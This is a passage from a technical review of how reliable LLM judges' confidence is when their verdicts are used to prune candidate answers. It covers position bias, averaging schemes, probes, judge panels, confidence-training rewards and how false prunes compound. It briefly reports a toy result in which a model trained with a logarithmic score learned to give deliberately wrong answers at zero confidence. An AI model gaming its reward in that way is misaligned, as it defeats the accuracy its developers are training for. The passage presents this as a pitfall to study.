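p̄ − ½ = (p_d − ½) × (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²)

Here p_d is the probability from averaged log-odds, u = tanh(d/2) and t = tanh(b/2). The last factor is always between 0 and 1. In the example it is 0.52, so the distance from ½ shrinks from 0.24 to 0.125.

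Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds always pick the same option, but one average can reach a deletion threshold when the other doesn't. Suppose a pipeline discards the loser when the winner's averaged probability reaches 90%. A judge without position bias reaches that threshold when its preference d is at least 2.2. A judge with a position bias b of 1.90 needs a d of at least 3.3, which corresponds to 96.5% after averaging log-odds. The same threshold is therefore stricter for the more biased judge, and a developer who switches from one average to the other without adjusting the threshold will change how many options the pipeline deletes.

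If b is the same in every comparison, both averages rank the verdicts in the same order and so have the same AUROC. The rankings can differ when b varies. Suppose the judge gives an option in another pair probabilities of 0.70 and 0.66 in the two orders. Both averages are 0.68, so this verdict ranks above the first one (0.625) by average probability and below it (0.74) by average log-odds. Average probability favours verdicts that depend little on order, which seems better when a mistake can't be undone.

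Averaging log-odds has a further risk when probabilities are extreme. If the judge gives X a 0.99999 probability of being better than Y in one order and 0.10 in the other, the average probability is 0.55. But the averaged log-odds convert to a probability of 0.99, because the extreme value outweighs the other. A pipeline that discards the losing option at 95% confidence would then discard Y, even though the judge preferred Y in one of the two orders.

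Cai and colleagues have a good reason to prefer log-odds for ranking. They give each chatbot a score, and the log-odds of a comparison are the difference between the two scores. If X beats Y by 1 and Y beats Z by 1, X should beat Z by 2. With a b of 2, averaging probabilities turns these into log-odds of 0.45, 0.45 and 1.05, and the first two no longer sum to the third. They concede that the resulting error may be small in practice. A pipeline that combines many comparisons into one ranking has more reason to use log-odds than one that deletes an option after each verdict.

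### Results for Bidirectional Preference Entropy

Badshah and colleagues compared confidence from a single order with swap agreement and BPE, using the same four judges and three benchmarks as before. The table shows results for MT-Bench and the averages over all twelve combinations of judge and benchmark.

| Judge | ECE, one order | ECE, swap agreement | ECE, BPE | AUROC, one order | AUROC, swap agreement | AUROC, BPE |
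|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.239 | 0.193 | 0.143 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.685 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.234 | 0.204 | 0.174 | 0.704 | 0.679 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.198 | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.185 | 0.169 | 0.145 | 0.741 | 0.717 | 0.744 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.181 | 0.153 | 0.129 | 0.725 | 0.703 | 0.750 |

BPE had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC of the three in all twelve combinations. Using both orders also made the verdicts more accurate, by 1.5 percentage points on average and by 5 points for Qwen2.5-7B on RewardBench.

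Swap agreement never had a higher AUROC than a single order, although it requires running the judge twice. It has only two levels of confidence, which produces many ties, and it ignores the token probabilities. A developer who can read those probabilities therefore has little reason to count agreement instead.

BPE's second pass improved the ranking of verdicts much more for Qwen2.5-14B, where AUROC rose by 0.047 to 0.073, than for Llama-3.1-70B, where it rose by at most 0.009.

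The fall in ECE is weaker evidence that BPE helps, because the judges were already overconfident and averaging moves probabilities towards ½. For close comparisons, averaging has a similar effect to applying a temperature of cosh²(b/2), or about 2.2 when b is 1.90. Some of the fall would therefore occur even if the second order gave no information about which verdicts were wrong.

JudgeBench, where the wrong answers are subtly wrong, illustrates this. For Qwen2.5-7B, BPE cut ECE from 0.335 to 0.174, but AUROC rose only from 0.559 to 0.583, and accuracy fell slightly, from 59.6% to 58.2%. The judge became less overconfident but remained poor at distinguishing its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

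BPE had a lower ECE than a single order in all seven additional tests, which included JudgeBench, a safety dataset and a judge fine-tuned for pairwise comparison, but its AUROC was also lower in three of them. Accuracy rose in those three. Averaging may have corrected the errors that were easiest to spot and left those the judge makes confidently in either order.

In Badshah and colleagues' main table, verbalized confidence has a lower ECE than BPE in seven of the twelve combinations, although they write that BPE has the lower ECE in most configurations. BPE is still far more useful for pruning, because the AUROC of verbalized confidence is near chance.

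An average ECE of 0.129 is too high to apply a deletion threshold directly to the confidence, so a developer would still need labelled verdicts, for example to fit a temperature to the averaged probabilities. BPE also loses its advantage if the judge reasons before it answers and its token probabilities are all close to 0 or 1. The average is then close to 0, ½ or 1, which is no more informative than checking whether the verdicts from the two orders agree.

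### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

If a judge's position bias b is about the same in every comparison, a developer can estimate it once by averaging half the difference between L₁ and L₂ over a sample of swapped pairs. The developer can then use that estimate to correct verdicts from a single order.

Cai and colleagues show that the position bias, b, can be estimated without swapped pairs. Suppose a judge compares X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, and always sees the first-named option first. Each comparison's log-odds equal the difference between the two options' scores plus b. The score differences cancel when the three log-odds are added, leaving 3b.

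One test used the five judges whose verdicts depended most on order, on a dataset of human comparisons of chatbots. Removing 95% of the copies with the options swapped made a ranking method that ignored order much worse at predicting held-out human choices, while a method that estimated each judge's bias remained stable. But these methods rank whole chatbots from thousands of verdicts, so errors in individual comparisons can average out.

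When deciding which options to discard, each comparison matters by itself, and the order bias b may vary between pairs. In a simulation where it did, the estimation error of Cai and colleagues' two main methods at least doubled, though both still did better than ignoring order. Subtracting an average b from a single verdict can also overcorrect, making the judge confident in whichever option came second.

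CalibraEval, which Haitao Li and colleagues introduced before SCOPE and DIAL, is a more flexible correction of this kind. Without using labelled verdicts, it learns an adjustment to the judge's probabilities that makes the predictions consistent when the options change places. The only constraint is that the adjustment never reverses the order of two probabilities.

For example, if a judge gives 87% to the first of two equally good answers, CalibraEval should adjust 87% to 50%. An answer listed first with 80% then loses, so CalibraEval can reverse verdicts, which temperature scaling never does. But two answers that were each listed first and received 95% get the same adjusted probability, even if only one of them would keep its lead when the order is swapped. Judging both orders can show which one would.

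### Lists of scores and criteria

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, but its prompt often lists the possible scores with a description of each. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of that list matters. They had six open-weight judges score texts from 1 to 5, and varied the order of the list so that each score appeared in every position equally often.

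A judge without position bias would pick the score in any given position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the last-listed score 31.4% of the time and the first-listed score 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, picking the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias. Telling the judges to ignore the order made practically no difference. Giving them two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

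Removing the bias is useful only if the scores then agree better with people. To test this, Xu and colleagues averaged ten scores per text, either from ten different orders or from the same order ten times. They measured the correlation with human ratings for six judges on two datasets. Averaging over different orders gave a significantly higher correlation in eight of the twelve combinations of judge and dataset, and a significantly lower one in none.

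The gains went mainly to judges with a strong position bias. GPT-OSS-20B gained 0.075 on a set of short stories and 0.083 on SummEval, while the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B gained about 0.02 on each. The small gain of GPT-OSS-120B on SummEval was still significant, so Xu and colleagues slightly overstate the pattern when they write at one point that permutation helps only strongly biased judges. A strong bias also doesn't guarantee an improvement. Gemma-3-12B had the second-strongest bias of the six judges by their estimate, but its correlation on the stories didn't improve.

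Xu and colleagues found that averaging over three different orders gave 70% of the improvement from averaging over ten, and five orders gave 87%. Repeating the original order ten times gave only 8%, because the judges ran at a temperature of zero and returned nearly the same score each time. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. A handful of random orders is therefore a sensible substitute for all K! permutations when a judge has many options, though the study tested lists of scores, not lists of competing answers.

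The order of the options can affect which response is selected even if the correlation hardly changes. On prompts with four candidate responses, averaging over ten orders instead of using the fixed order changed the top-scoring response on 15% to 41% of prompts, and on 21% to 38% even for the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B. On those prompts, a pipeline that keeps only the top response would have deleted a different set of candidates. Some of these changes are probably broken ties, since averages of ten scores tie less often than whole numbers do, and the experiment doesn't establish which choice was better.

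The order of the criteria also affects the scores. When a judge scored several criteria in one prompt, moving a criterion to a different place in the list significantly changed its average score in 58 of 60 tests, by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale. A filter like LegalOne's can discard an example for one low subscore, so the order of the criteria could determine whether a good example is kept.

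### Errors that are the same in every order

Averaging over orders removes only the part of an error that changes with the order. Suppose a judge also has a preference e for X that has nothing to do with quality, perhaps because X is longer:

L₁ = d + e + b

L₂ = d + e − b

Averaging cancels the position effect b and leaves d + e. More permutations will not remove e. The same limit applies to repeated scoring in tree search.

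Averaging over both orders doesn't remove a judge's preference for longer answers. If X is the longer answer, it is longer in both orders, so a judge biased towards longer answers favours X both times. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model could treat this preference in the same way as position bias, because its sign flips when the options swap places. However, only the difference between the first option's length and the second's changes sign, and the bias towards X stays the same. Correcting for length requires an estimate of how much length alone affects the verdict, which a swap doesn't provide.

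Averaging can make an error look more trustworthy when the judge makes it in both orders. For example, a judge comparing a short correct proof with a long, polished wrong one might favor the wrong proof with 0.92 confidence when it comes first and 0.88 when it comes second, for an average of 0.90. A rule that discards an option once the judge is 90% confident that the other is better would then discard the correct proof, and the agreement between the two orders would make that decision seem safer than a single verdict would.

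Cai and colleagues find that judges can still differ systematically from people after the correction for position, so their method also uses human comparisons. For a pruning pipeline, the labelled verdicts should include cases in which the better option is shorter or plainer, because swapping the order doesn't reveal a judge's bias toward longer or more elaborate options.

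## Are there better signals of when a judge is wrong?

Swapping the options catches only the errors that depend on their order. To catch other errors, developers can run the judge repeatedly, show it different examples, examine its internal state, consult other judges, or train it to state its confidence accurately. All of these can improve calibration, but few have clearly improved discrimination in tests on judges.

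### Repeated runs

The share of repeated runs that agree with the majority verdict can serve as the judge's confidence. This requires neither labels nor token probabilities, so it works with any model, but ten runs take ten times as much compute as one.

If the judge replies with a single letter, repeated runs give no information beyond its token probabilities. A judge that gives "A" a probability of 0.8 picks A in about eight runs out of ten (at the standard sampling temperature of 1), so the count is a noisy estimate of a number that one run provides exactly. This noise is a problem for pruning because all ten runs will pick A about 11% of the time, making the verdict look certain. Repeated runs are more informative when the judge reasons before answering, since each run can follow a different line of reasoning.

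But a judge can also make the same mistake every time. In the JudgeBench study by Tian and colleagues, agreement over ten runs had a higher ECE than stated confidence for nine of the 14 judges. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 64.3% of the pairs with either method, but its ECE rose from 0.180 to 0.345 when measured by agreement. If it was overconfident throughout, that means its runs agreed about 99% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's ECE fell from 0.121 to 0.072, partly because taking the majority verdict raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 85.4%.

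Radharapu and colleagues found that repeated runs made Llama judges overconfident and Qwen judges underconfident, so a developer can't assume one correction will suit both. They tried 5 to 30 runs and saw little improvement beyond 10.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time at a temperature of 1, but warns that a preference for the first option can still decide the majority vote. Alternating the order of the options between runs would remove that bias without adding runs.

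Agreement can also mislead when models answer questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 model answers to each question in tests of graduate-level science and competition maths. In one group of results on the science questions, 77% of the entries showed strong agreement, and 48% of those were wrong.

### Simulated Annotators

Instead of repeating the same prompt, a developer can vary it. *Trust or Escalate* introduced Simulated Annotators, in which each prompt contains several comparisons that one human annotator has already labelled. The judge then gives its token probabilities for the new comparison as if it were continuing that annotator's work. With N annotators, the confidence is

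c = max over y of (1/N) × Σⱼ P(y | new comparison, examples from annotator j)

where y is one of the two verdicts. The standard version uses five annotators with five examples each, so it takes five passes with long prompts, along with token probabilities and a small set of human labels.

Compared with ordinary logit confidence, this lowered GPT-4-turbo's ECE on AlpacaEval from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. It also raised Mistral-7B's AUROC from 0.457 to 0.632.

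About four-fifths of that improvement came from showing the judge varied examples, whatever their labels, even though the method's name suggests that it works by imitating different people. When *Trust or Escalate* gave GPT-4-turbo the same examples with random labels, the judge's ECE was still 0.113 and its AUROC 0.705. Real labels mattered more on TL;DR, the summary dataset, where they raised the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.755, while random labels raised it only to 0.734.

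These results date from 2024, and a 2026 retest was less favourable. Badshah and colleagues tested Simulated Annotators with two Qwen2.5 judges on three benchmarks. Simulated Annotators had a lower ECE than single-order logit confidence in all six combinations, but its AUROC was lower too. Bidirectional Preference Entropy had a higher AUROC than Simulated Annotators in all six, using two passes instead of five.

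In their retest, Badshah and colleagues counted how many of the five simulated annotators agreed with the majority, whereas the original method averages the annotators' probabilities. A count of five votes allows only three levels of confidence (three, four or five in agreement), and the resulting ties may explain part of the drop in AUROC. A developer who uses the method should therefore average the probabilities.

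### Linear probes

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small formula that turns a hidden state into a prediction. Radharapu and colleagues use one to predict whether a judge's verdict is right:

confidence = w · h + b, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here h is the hidden state at the last token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The hidden state comes from a layer chosen by validation, usually a middle one. Training adjusts only w and b, not the judge, to minimize the Brier score on labelled verdicts. The judges reasoned before answering and were told to express any doubts as they did so, so the hidden state could reflect those doubts too.

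Radharapu and colleagues trained each probe on 4,000 verdicts from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which contains pairs of responses in which one is objectively correct, as well as human choices between chatbot responses. They tested the probes on other PPE verdicts and on two benchmarks not used in training. The table gives the average ECE of six judges, three prompted and three fine-tuned for judging.

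| Test set | Stated confidence | Majority of ten runs | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.134 | 0.165 | 0.042 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
| JudgeBench | 0.162 | 0.190 | 0.085 |
| RewardBench | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.129 |

The probe needs only one run of the judge, as does asking for a percentage, so both use about a tenth as much compute as ten runs. On the first three test sets, the probe was much better calibrated than either alternative.

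On RewardBench the order reversed, mainly because that benchmark is easy. A fine-tuned judge based on Llama 8B was right on 84.4% of the pairs there, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.007. On JudgeBench it was right on only 54.9%, with an ECE of 0.263. Those figures imply that its average stated confidence was about 84% on RewardBench and at most 81% on JudgeBench. The judge gave almost the same confidence on both benchmarks, and that confidence happened to match its accuracy on RewardBench.

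The probes were trained on harder comparisons, so their confidence was too low on RewardBench. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence when pruning options. A developer with labelled verdicts from an easy domain could correct the probes' confidence afterward.

The greater obstacle to using a probe is that it needs the judge's hidden states, which commercial services don't normally provide, and thousands of labelled verdicts to train on. A developer who fine-tunes or replaces the judge may have to train a new probe.

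### Combining judges

Different judges might make different mistakes, so agreement between them should be better evidence that a verdict is right than agreement between runs of one judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that different judges agreed on 76% of verdicts, ten points lower than one judge's agreement with itself across runs. Disagreement with a second judge therefore flags some doubtful cases that rerunning the first would miss.

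But judges share more errors than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges and estimated that together they provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for n equally correlated judges gives the same result:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

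As n grows, this approaches 1/0.21, or about 4.8, so adding more judges with the same correlation never gives a pipeline the equivalent of five independent ones. More varied judges would help more than a larger panel of similar ones, and even a weak judge can be worth including. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) points out that a weak judge's disagreement can mark a case as uncertain, and that a developer with labelled comparisons can correct or even reverse a consistent bias.

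Voting ignores the reasons behind each verdict, so Tian and colleagues proposed LLM-as-a-Fuser, which uses them. Each judge on a panel gives a verdict, a confidence score and an explanation. Another model, the fuser, reads all of these along with the question and the two responses, then gives its own verdict and confidence. This requires running every judge and making a final call with a long prompt, but it doesn't need token probabilities.

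| JudgeBench | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B judging alone | 77.4% | 0.118 |
| Majority vote of the panel | 80.0% | 0.108 |
| Vote weighted by entropy | 81.7% | 0.085 |
| Qwen3-235B as fuser | 86.3% | 0.064 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as fuser | 68.6% | 0.214 |
| GPT-4o as fuser | 49.7% | 0.441 |

The choice of fuser evidently matters a lot. Qwen3-235B overruled the majority correctly 34 times and wrongly 12 times. GPT-4o overruled it correctly 6 times and wrongly 112 times, so it would have done far better by accepting the vote. DeepSeek-R1 was also less accurate as a fuser than when judging alone, at 76.9%. A developer can't tell from a model's strength as a judge whether it will be a good fuser, so they have to test it on labelled comparisons.

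It is also unclear whether the best fuser's confidence identifies its mistakes. Tian and colleagues don't report AUROC, but they give a Brier score of 0.12. A judge that was right 86.3% of the time and always gave 86.3% as its confidence would score about the same (0.863 × 0.137 = 0.118). Fusing improved the verdicts, but the fuser's confidence may not help much in choosing which of them to act on.

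### Training a model to state its confidence

The last approach changes the model itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a reinforcement learning method called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward combines correctness with a Brier penalty:

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

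p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

which is highest at c = p, so honest confidence pays best. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model can't gain by giving worse answers that are easier to be certain about.

Not all penalties have that property. The logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but adding it to the reward for correctness gives an expected reward of p + p log(p) + (1 − p) log(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. In a toy experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model trained with the logarithmic score learned to answer this way, with an ECE of 0 and an accuracy of 0. One trained with the Brier penalty reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02. A judge trained with the logarithmic score could do the same by replying with neither letter, at 0% confidence, whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%.

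ConfTuner, another method from 2025, avoids reinforcement learning. It fine-tunes the model with a Brier-type loss on the probabilities of the confidence tokens.

Under RLCR, a model can learn only from the confidence values it tries, a weakness that several 2026 methods try to fix. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before training, three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. It also proves that the training signal for a confidence value shrinks in proportion to how rarely the model uses it. After RLCR, one model's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

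Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training question 50 times. The target confidence for an attempt is halfway between the share of attempts that were right and the result of that attempt, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 were right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The training set then includes every target value equally often, so the model learns to use the whole scale. This step lowered the ECE of RLCR from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other questions.

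*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CREDO, which measures a model's confidence by the relative probability of two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of asking the model for a number. Training can then adjust this probability directly, without sampling numbers and rewarding them.

This gives a pipeline much finer control over its threshold. After RLCR, the stated confidences allowed only 15 different thresholds on maths problems and 12 on code, while CREDO allowed 372 and 932. In the half of the answers each model was most confident about, CREDO was right on 98.6% of the maths problems and 88.5% of the code problems, compared with 95.2% and 80.9% for RLCR. CREDO also answered more questions correctly overall, so only part of this improvement comes from better confidence.

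RLCR, ConfTuner, CalibSFT and CREDO are designed for models that answer questions, and they have been tested only on that task. The closest test on judges is in *Judging with Confidence*, which evaluates a Brier-based reward. The newer methods should also work on judges, because a labelled comparison has a right answer like any other question, but they haven't been tested on them.

### Which signals improve discrimination

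The table compares each signal with the baseline its study used, which is logit confidence for Simulated Annotators and stated confidence for the rest. Figures that cover several judges are averages.

| Signal | Tested on | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs, seven judges | Judging | 0.157 → 0.177 | 0.604 → 0.607 |
| Simulated Annotators, GPT-4-turbo | Judging | 0.217 → 0.095 | 0.642 → 0.723 |
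| Simulated Annotators, two Qwen2.5 judges | Judging | 0.208 → 0.154 | 0.706 → 0.627 |
| Linear probe, seven judges | Judging | 0.157 → 0.091 | 0.604 → 0.616 |
| RLCR, maths | Answering | 0.344 → 0.145 | 0.719 → 0.824 |
| RLCR, other questions | Answering | 0.469 → 0.312 | 0.657 → 0.694 |

The rows for repeated runs and linear probes come from JudgeBench. The AUROC for repeated runs is for semantic entropy, a related measure of how much a model's outputs differ in meaning between runs. Semantic entropy had almost the same AUROC as stated confidence but took several times as much compute.

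Linear probes improved calibration far more than discrimination. Their AUROC was less than two points above that of stated confidence for five of the seven judges, and lower for GPT-OSS-20B. Only Llama 8B gained much, from 0.468 to 0.524, which is still close to chance. Stated confidence did better in this test than in Badshah and colleagues' study, where its AUROC was near 0.5, possibly because the judges in this test reasoned first. Token probabilities did worse than stated confidence, with an average AUROC of 0.525, as one would expect when the judge has already reached its verdict while reasoning.

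The largest gain in discrimination came from RLCR on maths, the subject the model had trained on. The gain on other questions was much smaller. Wang and colleagues write that AUROC failed to rise during RLCR training, but in their final results it was well above the original model's. Adding CalibSFT raised AUROC further, to 0.863 on maths and 0.713 elsewhere. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning was less reliable. On questions outside maths, it cut ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

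Another way to improve discrimination takes much less computation. When a model is about to state its confidence, it assigns a probability to each number it could write. Fan and colleagues averaged those numbers, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the single number the model wrote. G-Eval does much the same with ratings. Averaging breaks many of the ties that make stated confidence so uninformative.

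Averaging improved AUROC in all 14 comparisons. For the untrained model, AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.765 on maths and from 0.690 to 0.782 on code, although ECE stayed high, at 0.442 on maths and 0.389 on code. Averaging requires token probabilities but no training or extra runs, so it would be easy to test on a judge that already states a percentage.

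## What is lost when a wrong verdict deletes an option?

Even a judge with a good confidence signal sometimes keeps a bad option or deletes a good one. Keeping a bad option adds some computation, but if the judge deletes the last good one, the pipeline can no longer produce a correct result in that run.

This difference determines how sure a judge should be before it deletes anything. Suppose exploring an option costs c, a correct result is worth V, and q is the probability that the run would succeed with this option and fail without it. Deleting the option saves c and loses qV on average, so it pays only if

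q < c / V

If a correct result is worth 100 times what it takes to explore one more option, discarding an option makes sense only when q, the probability that doing so loses the correct result, is below 1%. A judge's confidence that A is better than B isn't enough to determine q, because q also depends on which other options remain.

### How false prunes compound

Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues work out both losses for tree search in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026). They call a partial solution viable if at least one continuation leads to a correct result, and dead otherwise. As the search runs, it abandons any partial solution that a judge considers dead.

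Let a be the false-prune rate, the probability that the judge wrongly abandons a viable partial solution. A path to a correct result survives the first check with probability 1 − a. It survives the second with probability 1 − a again, and so on. Over M checks,

P(path survives) = (1 − a)^M

With a = 0.05 and M = 10, this is 0.60, so a judge that keeps 95% of viable partial solutions loses the path in four runs out of ten.

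| False-prune rate | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

This holds even if the errors aren't independent, as long as a is the error rate at each check among paths that have survived so far. If the rate varies along the path, the survival probability is the product of the survival rates at each check, which is never higher than the formula gives for the average error rate. For example, if nine checks are perfect and one deletes the good option half the time, the average error rate is 5%, but the path survives only half the time.

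Solving the formula for a gives the highest rate a developer can tolerate. To survive with probability s, a path needs

a ≤ 1 − s^(1/M) ≈ log(1/s) / M

For a correct option to have a 95% chance of surviving every check, the judge's false-prune rate per check can be at most about 0.5% over 10 checks, or 0.26% over 20. Doubling the depth of the search roughly halves the maximum false-prune rate.

If a judge never discards a viable partial solution but misses some dead ends, the search has to explore the branches below those dead ends. The extra work is at most the sum of the sizes of those branches, and with enough time the search still finds a solution.

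The false-prune rate is the share of good options that a judge deletes, and it is easily confused with the share of deletions that are wrong. Suppose each step offers eight options, only one of them good, and a judge deletes four at random. On average, only 12.5% of its deletions are wrong, because seven of the eight options are bad. But it deletes the good option half the time, so a path made up of the good options has about a 0.1% chance of surviving ten steps.

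### A test with deliberate errors

Phua and colleagues measured the two kinds of error on 3-SAT, a logic problem where the goal is to find true or false values for a set of variables (here 50) that satisfy a list of constraints. The verifier they study in most of the paper is a transformer with about 6 million parameters, far smaller than a chat model. It was trained on records of a solver's searches and can't read ordinary text. For this test they replaced it with an exact solver, which always correctly determines whether a partial solution can still be completed, and then flipped some of its verdicts at random.

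| Error rate | Problems solved when viable states were called dead | Problems solved when dead states were called viable |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 100% |
| 20% | 55.9% | 100% |
| 30% | 17.4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |

The solver still solved every problem when it missed half of the dead ends, but it solved none when it wrongly abandoned half of the viable states.

The solve rates are well above the formula's survival rate for a single path. With about 20 checks per path and a false-prune rate of 5%, a given path survives 36% of the time, but the search solved 96% of the problems. Many problems must have had several routes to a solution, so the search could lose one and still succeed. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on the solve rate, and it is most accurate when there is only one route.

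At the 5% error rate, about 35% of the solver's "dead" verdicts were wrong, which again shows that we can learn little from the accuracy of the deletions. Most of the states it checked were viable, so even a low false-prune rate produced many wrong deletions.

Keeping every option isn't a good policy either, because the extra work from bad options, though bounded, can exceed the budget. A search that backtracked only when it hit a contradiction solved 50.8% of the problems, with about 518 backtracks per solved problem. With perfect advance warning of dead ends, it solved all of them with 1.9 backtracks each.

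Phua and colleagues also trained a small network to recognize dead ends in advance. It deleted too many viable states to be useful, even after they increased the training data more than tenfold. Most dead ends in the training data were easy, while the search encountered hard ones near its decisive choices.

### Why asking again may not help

An obvious way to lower the false-prune rate is to score each option several times and average the results. Qian and colleagues use a simple model to show when this fails. Let μ be an option's true value, such as its chance of leading to a correct result on a scale from 0 to 100. Each score the judge gives is

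score = μ + bias + noise

The noise differs from one score to the next and averages out. The bias can differ between options, but it is never larger than L in either direction. The average of n scores is then, with high probability, within u(n) + L of the true value, where

u(n) = √(2σ² × ln(π²n²K / 3δ) / n)

Here σ measures the size of the noise, K is the number of options, and δ is the chance of failure the developer accepts. As the number of scores n grows, u(n) shrinks towards zero, roughly halving each time n quadruples. L stays the same however often the judge repeats its scoring.

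Suppose L is 5, and two options average 82 and 76 after many scores. The first option's true value could be as low as 77 and the second's as high as 81, so the second may be better. Even once the noise is gone, the measured gap has to exceed 2L, or 10 points, to show that the higher-scoring option is better. Qian and colleagues add a tolerance ε, the loss of value a developer will accept, so their rule deletes an option only if the measured gap exceeds 2L + ε.

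The bias can also make a measured gap smaller than the true one, by up to another 2L. A true gap above

4L + ε

is therefore large enough to guarantee that the rule will eventually delete the worse option. With L = 5 and ε = 2, that is 22 points. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the bias sometimes makes the gap look larger instead.

When the gap between two options is small enough for the judge's biases to hide it, no method can tell from the scores which option is better. Suppose option A is worth 80 and B is worth 70, but the judge underrates A by 5 and overrates B by 5. Both average 75. They would also both average 75 if the values and biases were swapped. Because the scores are identical in both cases, collecting more of them would not help.

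| True gap (L = 5, ε = 2) | What repeated scoring can do |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 | It doesn't matter which option survives |
| 2 to 10 | Finding the better option can be impossible |
| 10 to 22 | Finding it may be possible, but the rule doesn't guarantee a deletion |
| Above 22 | Enough scores allow a safe deletion |

A true gap just above 22 points can require a very large number of scores from the judge. The number grows roughly with 1/(gap − 4L − ε)², so a gap of 32 points requires about four times as many scores as a gap of 42.

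The main practical difficulty is that nobody knows L for a real judge. Qian and colleagues set their deletion threshold from labelled tasks instead of trying to estimate L.

### The travelling-salesman experiment

Qian and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in the travelling-salesman test described earlier. They computed the shortest tour exactly for 24 problems. At several points along each tour, they had Ministral-3-14B, a small open-weight model, score eight candidates for the next city. Some of these points were spread evenly along the tour. At the others, called conflict frontiers, the best next city was not the nearest one.

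The table shows how the best next city fared with one score per candidate and with the average of 16 scores. The last row gives the results expected from random scores without ties, for comparison.

| Points on the tour | Scores averaged | Points behind the leader | Average rank | Deleted when keeping 4 | Deleted when keeping 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 1 | 16.7 | 4.64 | 54.2% | 27.1% |
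| Evenly spread | 16 | 9.5 | 4.58 | 52.1% | 24.0% |
| Conflict frontiers | 1 | 20.5 | 5.11 | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Conflict frontiers | 16 | 12.3 | 5.11 | 64.4% | 39.1% |
| Random scores | | | 4.50 | 50% | 25% |

Averaging brought the best city's score closer to the leader's, but its rank barely moved.

At the evenly spread points, the judge did no better than random scores, so repetition had no useful signal to bring out. At the 87 conflict frontiers, it did worse than random scores, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that repeated scoring can't make up for a judge's lack of skill at a task. It is weaker evidence about a judge that ranks options fairly well but has a moderate bias, for which averaging could help more.

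The errors also compounded, because each problem had up to four conflict frontiers. If the best city survives each one with probability 1 − 0.644 = 0.356, it survives all four only 1.6% of the time. In the experiment, it survived in none of the 24 problems when the search kept four candidates, and in one when it kept six. At the evenly spread points, it survived in four problems when the search kept four candidates, and in eight when it kept six.

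If a wrong verdict deletes the best next city, the search can still return a slightly longer tour, so the loss is less serious than deleting the only solution to a logic problem. Qian and colleagues counted how often the optimal path survived, but did not measure how much longer the remaining tours were.

### Asking different questions

Asking judges about different aspects of a solution helps more than repeating the same question. Guan and Du compared three ways of deciding each match in a knockout between candidate answers: asking a generic judge once which solution was better, asking it five times and taking the majority, and asking five judges about different aspects, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge.

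On the four tasks with right and wrong answers, asking the judge the same question five times raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points over asking it once. Asking about five different aspects instead raised it by a further 2.0 to 13.3 points, with the same number of judgments. For GPT-5.2's answers to AIME problems, accuracy was 66.7% with one question, 69.3% with five repeats and 82.7% with five aspects. The same small model judged every aspect, with different instructions for each, so the further gain came from varying the questions.

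Text other than the option itself can also change a judge's verdict. Phua and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on complete search records. When it saw the same state with a different preceding history, it picked the same next action only 71% of the time, even though the history is irrelevant to whether a state is viable. A version that could not read earlier steps always made the same choice. It is unclear whether large chat models have this problem to the same degree, but giving a judge only the problem and the current partial solution would be an easy precaution to test.

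### Process reward models that expect too much

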